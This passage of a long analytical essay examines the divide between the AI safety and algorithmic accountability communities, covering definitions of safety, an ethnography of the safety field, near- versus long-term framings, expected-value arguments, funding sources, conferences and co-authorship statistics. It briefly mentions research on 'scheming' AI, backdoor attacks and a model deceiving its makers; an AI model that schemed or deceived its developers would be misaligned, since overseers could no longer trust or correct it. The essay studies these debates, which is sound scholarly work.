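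"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined accidents in a way that did not require AI safety to be separate from algorithmic accountability. The face classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested two years later did harm that presumably nobody intended, and too few dark-skinned faces in the training data may well have been the reason. Amodei and colleagues name poorly curated training data as a cause of accidents. They also propose an experiment on speech recognition, because existing systems did badly on noisy and accented speech and were usually overconfident about their wrong transcriptions. They treated accented speech as a convenient test of robustness, whereas an accountability researcher would have asked whose accents the system got wrong and what happened to those people next.

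Other cases fall outside the definition, such as software that discriminates because an employer wants it to, and the question of whether a court should use risk scores at all.

Critch and Krueger argued that fairness, accountability and transparency often ended up outside "AI safety" because of how engineers use the word. Engineers usually take "safety" to mean the absence of immediate danger to people's bodies or property, and these problems mostly pose no such danger. Critch and Krueger expected that to change, because unfair or unaccountable control of AI systems could threaten survival if those systems gain far more influence over the world. The broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend would have put fairness inside the field from the start.

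### An ethnography of the field

By 2022 AI safety had its own funders, reading list and career ladder. Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, had often met its members while a graduate student at Berkeley and thought of them as a close-knit group on the margins of academia. She set out with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang to describe how such a group comes to agree on what it knows. They published their ethnography, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

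Ahmed explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that she and her colleagues started with the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and 80,000 Hours, a careers website with roots in effective altruism. They then analysed four sites where they saw the AI safety community forming.

The first was online community-building, through web forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs working on them. In Ahmed's summary, its early case for AI safety was that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. She thinks funding has since reversed that imbalance.

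Forecasting also helped make AI safety a separate field. People in the field estimate when AI will match human abilities and how likely disaster is, and their estimates affect how they work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a takeoff within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

Research papers were the third place where the field took shape. Ahmed describes people posting work to forums without peer review and quickly building on one another's ideas, because the problem seems so urgent to them.

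The last was prize competitions. In 2022 the Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that could inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI, which it thought outsiders had not examined enough. The fund collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's exchange that November, before the deadline. Its offer to pay outsiders to prove it wrong suggests that the field was not a closed sect, although the fund still chose the questions.

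Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that these practices reinforce one another, and that members in companies, universities and government carry the results into public debate. The evidence is good on how members of the community talk to one another, but weaker on how closed the community is, because any group looks most insular on its own forums and career sites. Interviews could help show how closed it is, but a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the team's research on people working in alignment as a separate project. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists.

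The paper itself was published in a way somewhat like the habits it describes. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were having trouble getting published elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work.

### Outside the university

In the early years, people had little choice but to build the field this way. A young computer scientist who wanted to work on controlling superintelligence in 2005 would have struggled to find a supervisor, let alone a grant. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence argues that science in general, like a court, excludes some good evidence and so reaches the truth more slowly than some far-sighted individuals do. Its example is the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, many decades before climate scientists reached a consensus.

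The more recent defence of publishing outside conferences is that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in frontier AI is like three years in other fields. Researchers at non-profits also have a freedom to publish that company researchers have lost. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff there scrutinising papers, mostly for how they would look.

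These defences belong to different periods. Nobody was in a hurry in 2005, and alignment is no longer unfashionable. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that it is a "super, super hot topic" among students. Speed is the better argument today, but accepting it means giving up most outside criticism.

Working apart from other researchers has led to some wasted effort and some bias. The publication Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the field, reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, keep rediscovering existing methods. A group of researchers compared work on "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who wanted to see language in chimpanzees tended to find it. They noted that most papers reporting scheming come from a small set of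 overlapping authors in a close-knit community that has argued that human-level or superhuman AI could arrive soon. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

AI safety is less isolated than it is sometimes portrayed. A reader of Transformer objected that most participants in MATS, the field's best-known training programme, publish at a main conference, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) found that the field had no independent conference but held regular workshops at the big machine-learning meetings. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, maps co-authorship and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities and companies.

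A published conference paper may report an experiment that nobody else has repeated. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for independent replication, outside audit or external red-team testing of the main claim, and found none. The sample was tiny and read by one person, and given the margin of error, the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations at some length, so the researchers were candid about what might be wrong with their work.

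## Is the dispute really about near-term and long-term risk?

The distinction between near-term and long-term risk is partly right, but it groups together people who agree about very little and leaves out most of what the two communities argue about. Writers on AI often use it to say that the accountability community works on near-term problems, such as biased scores, and the safety community works on long-term ones, above all machines smarter than people.

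### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists want attention on existing AI, and futurists want it on AI that might one day transform the world. Baum traces the split to the "AI winter", the lean years after early predictions of human-level machines failed. Most researchers turned to narrow systems, and some felt they would lose respectability if they talked about general intelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng later compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a 2016 newspaper article, Crawford called such worries a distraction from discrimination by systems already in use.

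Ng and Crawford both count as presentists, although Ng builds AI systems and Crawford criticises the companies that do. The futurists are also mixed, since some want to build a general intelligence and others fear it. Baum saw this problem and suggested dividing people instead into "societalists", who care how AI affects society, and "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake. The accountability and safety communities would then both be societalists. That might help them win over indifferent engineers, but it would not resolve their dispute, and Baum expected societalists to keep disagreeing about which effects matter most.

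Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, kept the distinction between the two groups but argued that their concerns were connected. Today's policies and research directions can shape what happens much later, so people who care about the distant future have reason to follow present problems. People working on present problems could also use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

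### Capabilities and impacts

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and a research topic can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another.

The most useful distinction Prunkl and Whittlestone draw is between capabilities and impacts. Suppose recruitment software that exists today keeps a group of people out of a profession for a generation. Its capability is near-term, but its impact is long-term. A far more advanced system, if built, might do its damage within a week of release. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers who didn't separate the two would neglect the lasting effects of current systems, such as entrenched inequality or a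 slow change in what people expect to keep private. They placed the AI Now Institute at the near-term end for both capabilities and impacts. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford worked mostly on long-term impacts, but from systems at every level of capability.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that certainty and extremity mostly explain why people choose the work they do. A researcher who wants solid evidence will tend to study existing systems, while one who wants to prevent the worst outcomes has to accept speculation. They suspected that this tension was a main cause of the split.

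The labels had already led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey suggesting that few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. The labels have also become less accurate, since a safety researcher who expects AI to take off within two years is worried about a near-term risk.

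### What is left to disagree about

One remaining disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how soon. If progress might be fast or sudden, as many safety researchers believe, preparation cannot wait until today's problems are solved. Some accountability researchers start from the observation that many systems on the market do not do what their vendors promise. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites an ethics paper which argues that fears of losing control assume a competence deployed systems often lack. Both observations can be true, since a welfare office may buy software that barely works in the same year that a laboratory trains a model more capable than any before it. Time can at least settle the question of capability, and AI has already improved a great deal since Ng's remark about Mars.

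The two fields also disagree about what counts as evidence, and that disagreement will not resolve as easily with time. The accountability community built its reputation on documented cases, such as the arrest advertisements and the Broward County scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. Words related to injustice, recourse and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and words related to catastrophe and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the ethics work as concerned with tangible harms and the safety work as anticipatory.

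*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay from the University of Cambridge, points out that researchers who wait for documented harm are always reacting, and that reacting becomes less feasible as AI spreads into more important parts of society. But worries about human-level AI rest on such broad assumptions that they give little guidance on what to do today. The essay connects both problems to the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, its effects are hard to predict, and once they are clear, it is often too late to change them. It recommends studying the next five to fifteen years, where current trends still give researchers some evidence to work from.

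The communities also disagree about where harm comes from. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. If the danger lies in the system, a kinder owner does not help, because they would lose control of it too. If the danger lies in the institution, better control may make matters worse, as with the hiring agent that faithfully carries out a discriminatory brief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found signs of this disagreement in papers on governance, which ethics papers mostly treat as a way to assign liability and safety papers treat as a way to make systems robust and reliable.

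The dispute is also about who may decide. Methods that give affected people a part in designing a system are almost entirely absent from the safety papers. Stanford University, in its account of an AI safety workshop, calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much of the field's work. It also asks how people could keep contesting the rules that companies train into their models, as citizens contest a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience. But for sudden catastrophes, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) favours central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, because the harm could spread quickly through every system at once. Public consultation is slow, and a safety researcher who expects an emergency will want someone to have the authority to act.

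The two communities engage each other most directly over whose values an AI system should learn. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems and 32 that attacked the other side's framing. About three in ten papers in each group dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the papers that ignored the divide. Researchers trying to connect the fields use safety techniques to give a model values that people have chosen, while the critics doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. The counts are rough because a language model sorted the papers, and its scores at first agreed only modestly with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and sometimes revised their scores.

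Finally, people disagree about how much those not yet born should count. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention that someone would work on present injustice regardless of the forecasts if they believed that people owe more to the living than to future generations, or that the worst off come first. Baum found it ironic that equality, which is the reason to oppose racial bias in sentencing, also leads some futurists to treat that bias as a minor issue. Futurists often reason that if all lives matter equally, then future lives matter too, and there may be vastly more of them.

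### The expected-value argument

That conclusion rests on an expected value calculation. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 people are alive and another 99,000 will be born if humanity survives. A donor can either save five people for certain or pay for research that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

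| What the donor assumes | Expected lives from the research | Better than saving five? |
|---|---|---|
| Only living people count | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | No |
| Future people count equally | 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 | Yes |
| Each future person counts a hundredth as much | 0.001 × 1,990 ≈ 2 | No |
| Future people count equally, but the research lowers the risk a thousand times less | 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 | No |
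| Future people count equally, but there is a 49% chance that the research raises the risk by as much as it might have lowered it | (0.51 − 0.49) × 0.001 × 100,000 = 2 | No |
| Only living people count, but the research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | Yes |

The jump from 1 to 100 comes entirely from people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for including them when he compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. In the tiny world, the second war kills only ten more people, but it also prevents 99,000 lives and everything those people would have done. Parfit thought the second war was far worse for that reason. Someone who thinks nobody is wronged by never being born will use the first row.

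The result also depends on whether the research lowers or raises the risk, and by how much. When Ng doubts that anyone can work productively on advanced AI, he is in effect setting that amount to zero.

Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a summary of his paper on the subject, that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable. If the risk stays high, humanity probably does not have a long future to save.

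In Thorstad's simplest model, humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v, whatever r is. If the risk is 20% a century and research cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, the chance of surviving the century rises by 2 percentage points. If humanity survives, it can expect about five centuries' worth of value, counting this one, because the 20% risk recurs every century. The gain is 2% of that, or a tenth of a century's value. If the risk is 2%, cutting it by a tenth adds 0.2 points to the chance of survival, but the expected future is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same.

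A tenth of a century of human life is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. If the value of successive centuries rises from v to 2v, 3v and so on, the same effort is worth f × v/r. That is half of this century's value at a 20% risk and five times its value at 2%. In that model, pessimists about the risk have less reason than optimists to prioritize preventing extinction.

Pessimists can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect to last another thousand centuries if it survives this one, and the same two-point reduction in risk is worth twenty centuries. That is two hundred times the earlier answer, entirely because the forecast for later centuries has changed. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is unlikely to be true. Some people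 expect a well-aligned superintelligence to end the danger by protecting humanity, but that is another prediction about a machine that hasn't been built.

### Tiny probabilities and large ones

Bostrom argued in 2013 that, even on conservative assumptions, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. That implies a future of about ten million billion people. When so many lives are at stake, almost any far-fetched danger can outrank famine relief, as long as its probability is above zero. Many people take this as a sign that the method is flawed.

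Nobody can measure a change of a millionth of a percentage point or distinguish it from one a thousand times smaller, yet the table shows that mistaking one for the other can reverse the decision. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks are often scarce or unreliable, so the estimates rely on subjective judgement.

Many people who worry about AI reply that they never relied on tiny probabilities. Thorstad collects some of their estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, people at an Oxford conference put it at nearly one in five, and the astronomer Martin Rees gives civilisation an even chance of collapsing by then. These figures cover every cause, not just AI. But if AI accounts for even a modest part of such a risk, and research can remove some of it, the donor is in the last row of the table, where research is the better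 choice even if we count only the lives of people alive today.

This is the better argument, and it survives Thorstad's result, because he disputes only the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. A pessimist may even make a stronger case by leaving out the distant future. But the argument does not improve the evidence. One in six is a considered judgement rather than an observed frequency, and large guesses, small guesses and a sceptic's confident zero can all be equally poorly founded. The donor's calculation also needs an estimate of how much a particular research programme would reduce the risk, which neither Ord's figure nor Rees's provides.

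### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh argues that present harms might themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. If so, the two communities have been studying different stages of the same process. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. Ord defines a true existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh's alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which many lesser disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse that it cannot reverse.

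In a decisive catastrophe, one AI system reaches into every part of society, and each resource it captures helps it capture the next. In an accumulative one, many separate AI systems each damage a different part of society. The damage spreads between connected parts, and each shock leaves society less able to absorb the next. For example, people who have stopped believing what they read are harder to calm in a financial panic, and a government short of money is slower to repair a power grid.

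Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and household devices are easy to hijack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, rumours feed riots, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

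Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is much more tightly connected. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That disruption spread quickly, but the world recovered, so the example is not evidence that disruption on such a scale is permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. For now, the accumulative hypothesis rests on a scenario, as the argument about the paperclip machine does, although more of the elements of her scenario already exist.

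It still has a practical use. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. This monitoring would need the accountability community's skills.

But it would value their findings for what they show about existential risk, which is an odd reason to value them. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. A court that detains someone because of a faulty score has wronged that person even if society is no weaker as a result. If researchers have to show that an injustice might contribute to the collapse of civilisation before it counts, they have joined the safety community on its terms.

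### Who gets to define safety

Others have tried to join the two fields by broadening the meaning of "safety". In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They argue that a narrow technical approach is not enough and that researchers should study AI's risks within the social systems that AI is part of, as Lazar summarizes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Their argument directly addresses the disagreement about whether the AI system or the institution does the harm, and their title raises the disagreement about who decides.

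In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that safety research was already broader than its reputation suggested. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. They warned that defining the field by existential risk could put off researchers who do this work, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt the extreme predictions to oppose safety measures in general. Their review is good evidence that plenty of ordinary safety engineering exists, but weaker evidence about the people who call their field AI safety. It excluded the web forums where many of those people publish, and its search terms included any variant of "robust".

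Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest argument for extending "AI safety" to every harm from AI. They think a definition should explain what existing safety research has in common and should help to reduce harm, and that restricting the field to catastrophes does neither. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so it makes little sense to put the two problems in different fields. A narrow definition also requires anyone experimenting on today's models to claim that the results will apply to future ones, and the people most willing to claim this already accept the narrow definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not keep separate ethics and safety teams.

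They anticipate the worry that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. This is a fair answer, but ranking projects by the harm they prevent means choosing a row of the donor's table. A shared definition does not settle how to weigh future people or how likely a catastrophe is.

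Harding and Kirk-Giannini also concede that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm, and that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. So even their wide definition, which covers the study of biased classifiers, leaves out whether a court has any right to detain people because of a score.

The broader use of "AI safety" has drawn objections from both directions. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who thinks it absurd to use one term for preventing the end of civilisation and for making AI-generated pictures of mechanics more diverse. His comparison would be less persuasive with a more serious harm, such as wrongful detention. From the accountability side, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen,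 2023) responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, stretched the term to cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, objected that even this broad definition anchored policy to "safe AI".

Stix and Maas (2021) make a more modest proposal that doesn't require a shared definition. In *Bridging the Gap*, they borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on their reasons for it. Someone who fears that a model will deceive its makers and someone who fears that it will mistreat benefit claimants could both support a law giving outside researchers access to test it, though they would still have to agree on what to test for.

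## What kept the two communities apart: money, venues or ideas?

Ideas divided the two communities first. Both views of harm from AI existed before large donors funded either, and the communities would disagree about evidence and who should decide even without grants. Money and separate venues then let each community grow without needing the other. How much each factor matters is still partly a guess, because the two large studies of the split counted papers and co-authors but collected no data on funding.

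### Who paid for AI safety

The best-known early gift came from Elon Musk. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) that Musk would give it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Most of the money was for technical work, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), which counted Musk among its advisers. The rest was for research in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

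The institute chose 37 projects. One, mentioned in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, received $136,000 to study how people can keep meaningful control of AI weapons. Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also funded a joint grant of £1 million to CSER and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on its subject. The field must have been tiny if half of that grant could do this.

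Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) became the field's main charitable funder. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and chooses causes by the same criteria as 80,000 Hours. In 2017 it made a grant to the AI developer OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

AI developers pay for a large share of safety research by employing the people who do it. That spending doesn't appear in any list of grants, and it is hard to separate from product development. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is doing safety research, but is also making the chatbot easier to sell. Any total for safety funding depends heavily on which of these salaries it includes.

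### Who paid for accountability

The accountability community relied more on older American foundations with a history of supporting civil rights groups and journalism, such as Ford and MacArthur. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman led a joint fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The US National Science Foundation later ran and funded a grant programme on fairness in AI jointly with Amazon. Amazon was also selling face-analysis software that accountability researchers had criticised.

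The largest commitment came in October 2025, when ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. That averages $100 million a year, ten times Musk's whole gift. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) presents the initiative as a way to give people outside Silicon Valley a stake in the technology.

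Only part of the $500 million will reach people who study or contest algorithmic systems. The MacArthur Foundation, which co-chairs the initiative, lists five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The paragraph on security mentions driverless cars and automated lending decisions, but not the loss of control over advanced AI. The money is split between grants that each foundation makes itself in these areas and a smaller pooled fund that makes others.

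The MacArthur Foundation spread its own first round of funding widely, announcing $10 million for eight organisations. About $4 million went to groups close to the accountability community: $2 million to the AI Now Institute for its work on national security, $1 million to the Pulitzer Center for a network of reporters who cover AI, and $500,000 each to Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The other $6 million went to the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics and two Washington think tanks.

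The pooled fund made its first grants in 2026, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists them. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, among them AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google. Another $3 million went to a programme led by Data & Society that will hold discussions about AI in public libraries. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts.

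These sums make it hard to argue that donors care only about extinction, but they don't show which community has more money now. A fair comparison would need each community's yearly spending, excluding the arts grants from one total and the product work from the other.

### Company money at FAccT

Technology companies also pay for part of the accountability community's main conference. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that the 2022 meeting raised $365,000 from sponsors, 71% of it from companies. Amazon, Sony AI and DeepMind gave $75,000 each, and so did Luminate, a foundation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Sponsors covered nearly half the meeting's cost. Registration fees brought in $187,000, about $200,000 less than the conference spent on essentials such as the venue and streaming.

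FAccT has had an uneasy relationship with its corporate sponsors. It suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021 after Google fired two of its AI ethics researchers, according to CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*. In 2022 the steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors but accepted DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. A quarter of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. By 2025 Meta was a sponsor again, and ACM thanked it in *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025), along with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok and others.

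FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* bars sponsors from buying a place on the programme or deciding how the conference spends their money, and gives them no say over papers or speakers. For $75,000, a sponsor gets a large logo, free registration for eight people and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

Barocas and Hildebrandt worried about less direct effects. Sponsors might influence which questions people ask, deter critics who don't want to appear to endorse them, or get a head start in recruiting. A conference that depends on a company's money may also find it hard to refuse the company's demands. Their review covered only the conference, not research that companies fund directly, where a sponsor has more control over what people study.

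They also gave reasons to keep taking corporate sponsorship. It works as a kind of tax on companies that contribute to the problems the conference studies, and it keeps fees low for students and campaigners. Many foundations hold fortunes made in the technology industry and invest in the same companies, so they are not a clean alternative. An academic conference that seeks foundation grants also competes with groups that do frontline work.

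### Did the funders shape the agendas?

The order of events suggests that funders mostly backed people who already held views they liked. Yudkowsky's institute was fifteen years old and Bostrom's was ten when Musk made his gift, and researchers had already signed the open letter from Puerto Rico. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk on the researchers who called AI safety important: "I agree with them." In algorithmic accountability, Sweeney's study, the first FAT/ML workshop and ProPublica's investigation all came before the 2017 fund.

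But funders can change a field by choosing whom to pay, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 people work on AI safety, and half worry mainly about extinction while the other half worry about accidents with ordinary machines. A donor then pays for 30 more people who already worry about extinction. Four-fifths of the field now works on extinction, up from half. Students who arrive the next year will find most supervisors and jobs on that side, so they may well adopt a view they didn't arrive with. Ahmed's ethnography of AI safety describes grants, prizes and career advice reinforcing one another in this way.

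Some funders influence what groups propose as well as choosing which ones to support. Humanity AI's open call invites people who have not usually seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, and gives priority to projects that use open models, so a group that wants the grant has a reason to fit its plans to those terms. It is less clear whether MacArthur's grant to AI Now had this effect. The grant was for work on national security, a very different subject from biased risk scores, but MacArthur gave it to expand work that AI Now was already doing.

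Critics of corporate funding go further, comparing AI ethics to medical research paid for by tobacco companies. They argue that sponsors have steered the field towards technical fixes and paperwork and away from regulation. The record partly fits this claim. Laufer and colleagues found that FAccT's early work on accountability mostly proposed audit tools and voluntary standards. At the 2026 conference, 115 of the 325 accepted papers were mainly about evaluation and 40 were mainly about power and practice. But a conference made up largely of computer scientists might produce the same mix without sponsors, because evaluation is their expertise.

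Company money does not easily explain the split either, because the same companies support both communities. DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety researchers and have sponsored FAccT. The sums are very different, since a $75,000 sponsorship would not pay one researcher at a leading laboratory for a year. Still, the critics at FAccT have kept criticising their sponsors.

### Separate venues

FAccT is now large enough for a researcher to build a career around it. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 submissions, up 21% in a year. The organisers assign papers partly by what reviewers have published and which papers they ask to read, and they require authors to sign up as reviewers. This is a sensible way to find experts, but it also means that people already in the field judge most submissions. A safety researcher who submits a paper on deceptive models may have to persuade reviewers who study credit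 scores.

FAccT's description of itself doesn't rule out such a paper, though it doesn't list loss of control over advanced AI as a topic. The conference says it studies systems that influence access to things like credit, healthcare and parole, and that it asks whether computers should make such decisions at all.

Safety researchers have no equivalent of FAccT. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled papers from both fields, they could take the ethics papers from FAccT and its sister conference on AI, ethics and society. For safety, they had to extend an older collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to the subject. The two fields therefore differ in how they publish as well as where, and a researcher can build a reputation in one without being reviewed by anyone from the other.

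### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation through co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They then linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

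In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher. These percentages fit a split in which, out of every 100 collaborations, 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. If the same people had picked partners without regard to field, about 51 of the 100 would still have stayed inside one field, so the separation is well above chance but less dramatic than 83.1% looks at first.

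That arithmetic has no separate category for the "mixed" authors, whose papers match terms from both lists and who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either dropped them or assigned each one to the nearer side, but they don't explain which. If they dropped them, they measured how rarely the fields mix after removing the people whose work spans both. If they assigned them, someone with five safety papers and four ethics papers counted as a safety researcher, and her work with a similar colleague counted as evidence of insularity.

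The labels are also unreliable. Roytburg and Miller report in an appendix that, on a hand-checked sample, the keyword search had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which field a paper belonged to. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about biased hiring software.

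Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. If Ann has written with Ben and Ben has written with Carla, Ann and Carla are two steps apart.

| Share of author pairs within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of cross-field pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They take this as confirmation of a schism. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, so by this measure an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to a random ethics colleague. One likely reason is that lawyers and philosophers often write alone or in small teams, which leaves them far from everyone. By seven steps, the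 gap between cross-field pairs and the within-field average is no longer statistically significant.

The claim that contact depends on a few people is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that these central paths disappear once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The paths disappear with shuffled labels too, which is unsurprising because the best-connected 1% is only about 46 people.

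One omission probably biases the result in the other direction, so the real separation could be wider than Roytburg and Miller found. The study covers only conference papers, so it misses safety researchers who publish on forums and company websites. They may have fewer ties to ethics researchers than the people who go to conferences.

### Who argues with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of the papers, because people can read and answer each other without writing papers together. They scored each of the 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on "engagement", which is how directly it deals with the other field's positions, and on "integration", which is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high.

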